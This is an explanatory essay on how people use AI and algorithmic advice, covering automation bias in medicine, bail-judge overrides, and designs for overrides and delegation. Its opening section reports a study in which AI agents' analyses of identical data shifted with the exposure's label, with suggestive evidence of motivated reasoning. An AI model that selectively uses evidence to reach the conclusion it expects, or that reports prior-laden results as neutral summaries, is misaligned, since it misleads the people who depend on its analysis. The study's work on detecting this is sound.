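An AI system's answer to a neutral question may not be neutral, because its output also depends on associations it acquired in training. This matters most for AI agents, which can carry out a whole analysis by writing and running their own code. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents identical data under different labels. A framing effect is a change in the conclusion caused only by how the data are described.

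In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 artificial health records and had to say whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records described the exposure as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "X". When Yang asked beforehand, all four agents ranked alcohol as the most likely cause and the vaccine as the least likely. In the data, the exposure always raised the odds of cancer by 80% to 90%. An agent could find this by adjusting for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. If it also adjusted for later measurements, such as follow-up visits, the estimated effect shrank or disappeared.

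One agent, GLM-5.2, concluded that the exposure was harmful in every run when it was labelled as alcohol, but in only 12% of runs when it was labelled as the vaccine. Another, Claude Opus 4.8, based its answer on the misleading later measurements in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccine runs. Yang found differences in the same direction when the agents looked for manipulation in election results labelled as American or Venezuelan, and when they forecast the outcome of a war between China and Taiwan or between Turkey and Cyprus. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, because its yes-or-no conclusions changed with the label in the election task but hardly at all in the other two.

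Using background knowledge is often sensible. An agent that won't conclude from one set of records that a vaccine causes throat cancer may be showing good judgement about the real world, even though it is wrong about these artificial data. To test whether the agents were treating evidence selectively, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless but adjusting for the later measurements made it look harmful. Three of the agents finished with the misleading analysis more often for alcohol than for the vaccine. They tended to finish with whichever method gave the expected answer, whereas a belief that vaccine data needed a different method should have led them to favour the same method for the vaccine in both datasets. Yang treats this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning a selective use of evidence that favours a conclusion the agent already thinks is likely.

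An agent could combine its starting assumptions with the data correctly and still mislead a user who didn't know those assumptions. Suppose a doctor and an agent both begin with a 10% probability that a drug causes a side effect, and the data are nine times as probable if it does as if it doesn't. Both should update to 50%. If the agent reports only "50%", and the doctor takes this as a neutral summary of the data, she'll think the evidence is evenly balanced and stay at 10%. She would need the likelihood ratio of 9 to reach 50%.

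Clearer instructions reduced the framing effect but did not remove it. When Yang told GLM-5.2 to estimate the total effect of the exposure, it found harm in 28% of vaccine runs instead of 12%. When Yang also specified which measurements came after the exposure, the figure rose to 46%, still far below the 100% for alcohol.

A hospital could check for this problem by running an agent's analysis twice, once with the drug's name and once without it. If the conclusions differed, that would show that the name had affected the result, but not which conclusion was right. Removing the name can also remove information that a good analyst needs, such as how soon the drug could plausibly cause harm, so the doctors would have to supply that information separately.

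## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Suppose the ward software advises a transfer for a patient who is in no danger. The doctor can see normal blood tests and a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch, but she orders the transfer anyway. Psychologists call it a commission error when someone acts on wrong automated advice despite information that contradicts it. On another day, the software shows no flag for a patient who is getting worse. The doctor has come to expect a flag when something is wrong, so she doesn't notice that the patient is breathing faster. This is an omission error, and both kinds of error are forms of automation bias.

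The same doctor might also keep a patient on the ward after the software has correctly advised a transfer. Telling her to trust the software less would make that mistake more common, so anyone assessing a remedy for automation bias has to count the correct advice that the remedy leads people to reject.

### Early experiments with pilots

People also miss things when they work alone, so researchers can only show that an aid causes omission errors by comparing its users with people who do the same task without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made this comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in their flight-simulator experiment with students. The students without the aid did better, even though the aid was very reliable.

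Skitka's report *Automation* compares responses to identical events with and without an aid, and concludes that the omission errors came from having the aid rather than from general complacency. It also finds that people with the aid did modestly better whenever the aid made no error. The value of an aid therefore depends partly on how often it fails. If pilots handled 90% of problems correctly without an aid, 93% when the aid worked, and 60% when it failed, the aid would do more good than harm as long as it failed less than one time in 11.

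Professional pilots made these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of planes with computerized cockpits. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they often remembered seeing warning signs they had expected, even though the signs had never appeared. A hospital that asks its doctors why they followed a wrong recommendation may get similarly unreliable answers.

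### Why people accept wrong advice

Accepting advice usually takes less effort than checking it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse-gas emissions. The researchers had written these figures themselves and included errors. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect".

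The extra work of typing made participants reject fewer of the suggested figures, both wrong and correct. It didn't make them less accurate overall, as their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to type. A hospital that requires doctors to give a written reason for declining a transfer should likewise expect fewer refusals, including fewer justified ones.

Some people who seem to accept errors out of laziness may not know enough to recognize them. Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved a misspelt or invented number, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions.

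Another explanation is that people believe the machine is more accurate than they are. In the same experiment, participants with a favourable view of AI let more errors through, and sceptics were more accurate. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which gave sceptics an advantage. They also rejected more correct suggestions, so they might have done worse with a tool that was usually right.

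*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, although humans had written all of it. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried.

People may also watch less carefully because they treat the aid as a colleague who shares responsibility for keeping watch. If so, holding them accountable should help, but when Mosier and colleagues tried this with their pilots, they found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this could be because careful pilots tend both to check things and to feel responsible.

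A heavy workload leaves less time for checking. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had little time to decide. But Roy and colleagues cite studies that found automation bias even when people had only one task, so reducing the workload wouldn't remove it.

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" obscures these differences and can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose three radiologists miss the same tumour because the software didn't mark it. One never looked at that part of the image, one looked but saw nothing, and one saw a shadow and dismissed it. A warning not to trust the software might help the one who never looked but would probably do little for the one who looked and saw nothing.

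### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct BI-RADS category.

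| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

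The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% compares the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice to their accuracy with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did by itself. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists did without AI. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, correct suggestions raised it by about 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20.

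Researchers plant errors because a good system makes few of its own, and because its real errors tend to occur in difficult cases, where people also struggle. With planted errors, they can give the same case to two groups, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice, so the case's difficulty can't explain any difference between the groups' decisions. These experiments show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often advice is wrong in ordinary use or whether real errors are as convincing as planted ones.

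Overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the suggestions are wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy would be about 62%. If they behaved the same way when only 5% were wrong, it would be about 77%. But they might behave differently, since people who rarely see an error may check less carefully.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small study, published in July 2026, in which ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time when using the tool.

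The readers did not simply follow the tool. They gave the correct all-clear on healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). Both results could mean that readers were more reluctant to call anything cancer during the second reading, perhaps because they assumed unmarked tissue was safe. The researchers also chose the cases so that the tool was wrong about 28 of 60, which is far from ordinary use.

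Evidence from ordinary care is less alarming but still serious. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different users. Roy and colleagues describe an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the detection rate of the least skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most skilled by 14.5 points. In Dratsch's experiment, experience gave some protection against wrong ratings, but the most skilled readers' performance may suffer more when a tool fails to mark a cancer they would otherwise have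 found.

### Language-model advice with planted errors

Doctors who use a language model get a written argument with the answer, which may make errors harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

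Three reviewers, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3–19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the loss in the flawed cases was probably about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation may have been even larger.

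The trial is good evidence that errors in the advice made the physicians' answers worse. But both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether physicians would be better off without a tool that is wrong this often. It also can't show that the training failed, because all the physicians had received it and untrained physicians might have done worse.

### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

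People also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial of 50 physicians, those with access to a language model did not do significantly better than those with only the usual resources. The model alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected correct answers, but others may never have seen them because they asked the model poor questions.

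In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed how people can come to reject a good algorithm. In several experiments, participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, then chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human for later forecasts that could earn them money. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

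Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after receiving advice. They moved further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. This preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. It did not extend to national-security professionals, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight and were less accurate as a result.

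The two sets of experiments measured different things. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm's forecasts beside the true outcomes, so its mistakes were obvious, while Logg's saw advice without a record of mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose one forecaster, while Logg's could move their own estimates part of the way toward the advice. Someone who wanted to give an algorithm's estimate 40% of the weight and her own 60% would count as receptive to advice in Logg's experiments but might reject the algorithm in Dietvorst's.

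In a study by Beck and colleagues, some participants began with three wrong suggestions and others with three correct ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Those who saw the wrong suggestions had to notice the errors themselves, and many may not have. The radiologists in Dratsch's study, by contrast, had just received ten correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the next one.

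A doctor can both follow wrong advice and reject right advice from the same software. Suppose it gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and she follows 60% without being able to tell which are right. She accepts six wrong recommendations and rejects 36 right ones. If a warning lowers her acceptance rate to 40%, she accepts two fewer wrong recommendations but rejects 18 more right ones. To help her, a remedy would have to make it easier to tell right advice from wrong.

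### Thinking before seeing the advice

Designers can make people consider a case before they accept an answer, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants chose replacement ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than people who received advice and an explanation straight away.

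However, participants disliked these designs and gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people who enjoy it less are more likely to over-rely on AI, so the designs may be least effective for the people who need them most.

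A later trial tested AI advice that was usually good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of each case before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first. In both groups, the AI then summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed.

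Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% when they used only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% better (95% CI 1.1–16).

This is consistent with the earlier experiment. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group of clinicians, so its influence usually helped. A doctor who commits to an answer first has some protection against bad advice but may hold on to her own mistakes. Among the clinicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

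The AI's output also changed when the clinician answered first. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician answered first, but in only 3% when the AI did. The clinician's answer had probably influenced the AI's list. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's view.

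### Explanations

An explanation could help a doctor notice that advice is wrong, but a persuasive one could make the error harder to notice. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a summary of a review of 45 studies, reports that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but may also make them trust incorrect recommendations too much.

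*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that compared several formats for presenting GPT-4's answers. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

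| What GPT-4 gave | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% CI 5.3–19.2), and it may have come largely from better advice. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and the reasoning no longer made a significant difference when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed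 wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation.

Showing alternatives may not prevent people from fixating on one answer. When radiologists saw a list of five diagnoses, they often chose the first even when it was wrong. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so these percentages are based on different sets of cases. Some radiologists might also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without any advice.

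### Confidence displays and training

A confidence display could direct a doctor's attention to the advice that most needs checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one with 72 physicians who had received AI training. The physicians assessed six cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical confidence rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

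The physicians who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4–13.9). The display is more useful than a general warning because its light differed from case to case, so it could discourage physicians from accepting wrong advice without making them doubt all advice. But the trial can't show whether the overall accuracy figure contributed anything, because it was shown together with the light. The experiment with photographs of faces suggests that such a figure has little effect by itself.

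The planted errors probably also made the ratings look better than they would in practice. The researchers had added the errors to ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to share them. If ChatGPT itself made a mistake common to most language models, the others might well make it too, and the light would be green. A doctor who had learned to trust the light would then have even less reason to check. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that reliable confidence levels are harder to calculate for language models than for earlier predictive models.

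Training is the easiest remedy for an organisation to introduce, but these trials don't show how well it works because they didn't compare trained doctors with untrained ones. Paying people for accuracy seems to have little effect. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance to earn a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference, although the bonus was small and only the top 10% could get it.

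The content of training may matter more than its length. In simulator experiments, experiencing an aid's failure has affected people more strongly than experiencing its success. A hospital could therefore give doctors practice cases that include wrong recommendations and tell them afterwards which ones were wrong. The cases should include correct recommendations about as often as doctors will see them on the ward, or doctors may learn to reject the software's advice altogether.

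## Deciding when to override and when to delegate

A doctor who may decline the software's advice needs some idea of when to do so, and the hospital has to decide whether to let her decline it at all. The hospital should allow overrides freely if they mostly correct the software's mistakes, but consider making the advice binding if overrides mostly replace right advice with wrong decisions.

### The case for letting the model decide

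Comparisons between experts and formulas have favoured formulas since Meehl's 1954 book, in which he judged the experts better in only one comparison. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did better in 63 of these studies and experts in eight, with 65 ties, according to *Models*, a chapter of course notes on decision-making. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental-health practitioners and also found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

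The formula's average advantage is modest, and nearly half of the 136 studies were ties. A tie is still a reason to use the formula if it takes less time or money. For example, if a checklist predicts reoffending as well as an hour with a psychiatrist does, using the checklist lets the psychiatrist spend that hour treating someone.

A formula can also predict well with very little information. *Models* describes how the economist Orley Ashenfelter predicted the prices of Bordeaux vintages from summer temperature, the previous winter's rainfall and rainfall at harvest. His predictions explained more of the variation in prices than the ratings of experts who had tasted the young wine, even though those ratings influenced the prices. He could also make his predictions months earlier.

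One reason for this record is that a formula gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts. A loan officer may weigh income and debts sensibly on average but be harsher late in the day. A model fitted to a thousand of her past decisions would learn her usual weights and leave out most of the effect of tiredness, so it could predict defaults better than she does, even without any data on who defaulted. Researchers have found that models built from clinical psychologists' own judgements tended to beat most of those psychologists at telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones.

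Overrides have a poor record. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites research on hiring in which managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees. It also cites a study of patients with atrial fibrillation in which measurable differences between patients didn't justify most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. But a third study found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

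One argument for discretion is that a doctor at the bedside may have information that the model lacks. Meehl's comparison does little to test this argument, because both sides work from the same facts.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of when to override a model. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation, because the broken leg will keep him at home, and broken legs are too rare to have affected the equation's weights.

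The further a prediction is from the threshold for action, the stronger a new fact has to be to justify an override, and few facts are as strong as a broken leg. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so a fact has to be more than nine times as common among professors who stay at home as among those who go for staying at home to become the better prediction. A mild cold that is twice as common among those who stay at home lowers the probability only to 82%, so the sociologist should still expect the professor to go. On the ward, where the risk is 20% and the action threshold is 10%, a fact has to be more than 2.25 times as common among patients who stay well as among those who don't to justify declining the transfer.

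Meehl worried that people who are free to make exceptions make too many. The table shows how easily this can happen. Software gives 1,000 recommendations, and ten are wrong because it lacks a decisive fact. The doctor spots nine of the ten. In the ordinary cases, the software's advice is right 80% of the time. She sees something that looks decisive in about 5% of these cases too, but her exceptions there are no better than chance.

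| | Cases | Overrides | Overrides that help | Overrides that harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is missing from the model | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Ordinary cases | 990 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

She is excellent at recognizing broken legs, but her overrides still do harm twice as often as they help. For them to do no more harm than good, she could mistake at most about 15 of the 990 ordinary cases for broken legs.

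That standard is hard to meet because almost every patient has something unusual about them, such as running marathons or having just returned from abroad. Such details are vivid and easy to build into a story, while the evidence that they rarely matter is spread over hundreds of patients whom no single doctor remembers. The doctor also gets poor feedback. If she orders a transfer against the software's advice and the patient does well, she may conclude that she saved him, although he might have done just as well on the ward.

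### Bail judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied whether overrides help in practice by examining 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, across 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, but the detailed figures below come from the 2023 working paper.

An algorithm gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. The judges released 54% of these defendants anyway. They also detained 12% of those whom the algorithm recommended releasing, counting those who couldn't pay bail.

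A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about a defendant's risk or because she wants to release more or fewer people overall. Only the disagreement about risk tests her skill at prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest predicted risk. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before trial.

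Some of those 80 would be people whom the judge had detained, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers addressed this gap using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within a shift. The judges therefore faced similar defendants on average, but the share they released ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%.

A judge who released every defendant below a given risk score would reveal how the whole group behaves. Few judges do, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a straight line through the points and read off its value at 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. The researchers repeated this at many cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would produce at every judge's release rate.

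By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although the standard error is 14 points.

The result depends on the extrapolation. If the researchers had ignored the rota and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. They tried a more cautious extrapolation, extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best or worst about the few defendants left over. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The findings were similar when the researchers counted only violent rearrests, so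 the judges were probably not sacrificing accuracy on minor misconduct to prevent serious crime.

According to the paper, releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because more people would have been released, the number who committed misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 per 100 people arrested. The lower rate means that the judges tended to detain the wrong people, but detention still prevented some misconduct.

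### What the better judges did differently

The better judges didn't override the algorithm less often than the others, and they didn't differ significantly in experience, gender, race or political party. Police work was the only background that predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Skill also persisted, in that judges who did badly in the earlier half of their cases tended to do badly in the later half.

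Both groups used the facts that the algorithm uses in much the same way, so the difference probably came from how they used other information. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither is very useful for predicting risk. They were more likely to release people with an aggravating factor in the file, which does predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

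The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions fell mainly on people whom the algorithm rated as low risk, and misconduct among released defendants didn't fall noticeably.

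Better prediction may explain only part of the better judges' advantage. These judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose conditions on drugs and alcohol. If these measures prevented some misconduct, part of the advantage came from steps the judges took after deciding to release defendants. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention would also gain from the same measures.

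A court cannot reliably make the algorithm's recommendations binding only for the weaker judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. A limit on the number of overrides would restrict the better judges too. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released, and adding to the algorithm the facts that the best judges use. If this works, a judge's special knowledge gradually becomes part of the model, and she has less reason to depart from it.

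### Combinations compared with the better partner

The bail study compares a person who has the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

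| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. One experiment used the same design for two tasks and got different results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

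A hospital shouldn't conclude from the −0.23 that doctors would be better off without AI, because people with AI did better than people alone. That benefit may be somewhat exaggerated, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps. The figure also doesn't show that the hospital should remove the doctors. The hospital would first have to know whether the doctors or the AI are better at its particular task, and in the experiments this was known only afterwards. Most of the experiments also measured average accuracy, so they can't show whether people prevent a few rare but disastrous errors. Catching such broken-leg cases might justify keeping a person who slightly lowers average accuracy.

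The results varied greatly between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the −0.23 applies to that arrangement. Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference to the result.

The AI systems in these experiments are also old. Whether the person or the AI does better alone matters most, and this can change with each new model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians it advised. As models improve, giving a person the final say will probably lower accuracy in more decisions, unless people learn when not to override the AI.

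### Dividing the work

An alternative to having software advise on every case is to give people and software separate parts of the task. People seem to be good at gathering information and worse at combining it, so they could leave the combining to a model. For example, a nurse could judge whether a patient is confused, which no sensor records, and enter the answer into the model. The model would then combine it with the other information, the step that the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment got wrong. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the idea remains almost untested in those experiments.

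A hospital could also divide the cases. In the invented example below, the model gives a clear answer for 70 of 100 patients and a doubtful one for the other 30. The percentages show how often each decision-maker is right.

| Who decides | 70 clear cases | 30 doubtful cases | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides all | 95% | 60% | 84.5 |
| Doctor decides all | 88% | 75% | 84.1 |
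| Model decides clear cases, doctor decides doubtful ones | 95% | 75% | 89.0 |

Dividing the cases is more accurate than giving them all to either the doctor or the model, and nobody has to combine two opinions about the same patient. It works only because the doctor is better than the model in the doubtful cases, and the hospital would have to check that she is. A case that is difficult for the model may be just as difficult for her, and if she were right only 55% of the time, those cases should go to the model too. She might also become less accurate if she saw only hard cases all day.

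Decisive facts that the model lacks, such as the professor's broken leg, are a greater problem when nobody reviews the cases with high-confidence predictions. Confidence in the prediction about the professor's evening may be high precisely because the model has no data on his leg. A hospital that automates decisions in such cases therefore needs a way for any nurse or doctor who learns a decisive fact to stop the automated decision.

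### Advising only when it is likely to help

Software can instead leave every decision with the doctor but give advice less often. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) consider settings where an expert makes her own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. They observe that the advice can improve her decision only if the two disagree, and that disagreements take time to resolve. Software should therefore withhold advice that is expected to do more harm than good.

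A simplified version of the calculation uses a yes-or-no decision in which both mistakes are equally bad. Let q be the probability that the AI is right when it disagrees with the doctor, a the chance that she accepts its advice, and c the cost of her time, measured in correct decisions. If she is no more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice, then

expected gain from advising = a × (2q − 1) − c

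If the AI is right in 70% of such disagreements, she accepts half of its advice, and c is 0.05, the gain is 0.15, so the software should give advice. If the AI is right in only 52%, the gain is −0.03, so the software should not give advice.

A model that is less accurate overall may help a doctor more if it is strong where that doctor is weak. Wolczynski and colleagues report that models designed this way added more value than standard ones, which sometimes made matters worse. But they used real data with simulated responses to the advice, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to a hospital ward.

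Under this formula, if a doctor accepts only 10% of the advice, the expected gain at q = 70% becomes slightly negative, so the software stops advising her. This saves time, but the doctor who most needs correcting no longer gets advice. She may also assume that the software's prediction matches her decision, when the software withheld its advice because she was unlikely to accept it. The screen should therefore distinguish "agrees" from "no advice".

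### A procedure for overrides

Where doctors keep the final say, a hospital can at least make their overrides testable. It can ask the doctor to name the fact that the model lacks, before anyone knows how the patient fares. A useful record might read:

> The model advises transfer because the patient's estimated risk is 20%, above the 10% threshold. The decision is to keep the patient on the ward. Ten minutes before the pulse reading, a nurse gave the patient an inhaler that speeds up the heart, and the model does not account for this because the dose is not yet in the record.

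"Clinical judgement" wouldn't be an adequate reason, because nobody could later check whether such a reason tends to be right. The same is true of "flight risk", which was enough in Kentucky. The doctor should also record separately whether she disagrees about the risk or about the losses. If she declines a transfer because the last bed is about to go to someone else, she is objecting to the threshold, and her decision is not evidence about the accuracy of the 20%.

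The form must be short, because extra work discourages justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, as it did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. A menu of common facts would reduce this effect. The hospital could also ask for a reason in a random sample of cases where the doctor accepts the advice, so that agreeing isn't always the easier choice.

Reviewers can then pool the results across doctors for each kind of fact. Suppose doctors kept 60 patients with scores of about 20% on the ward because of the inhaler. If the inhaler were irrelevant, about 12 should have deteriorated. If only two did, the risk was about 3%, well below the threshold, and the overrides were justified on average. Five patients would be too few to judge, because even at a 20% risk there is a one-in-three chance that none of them deteriorates.

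Overrides in the other direction are harder to review. When a doctor transfers a patient against advice, intensive care may prevent the deterioration she feared, so a good outcome is weak evidence about whether the patient needed the transfer. Bail researchers faced much the same problem with detained defendants, which they addressed by comparing judges. If a rota assigns patients to doctors more or less at random, the hospital can likewise compare doctors who often transfer patients against advice with doctors who rarely do.

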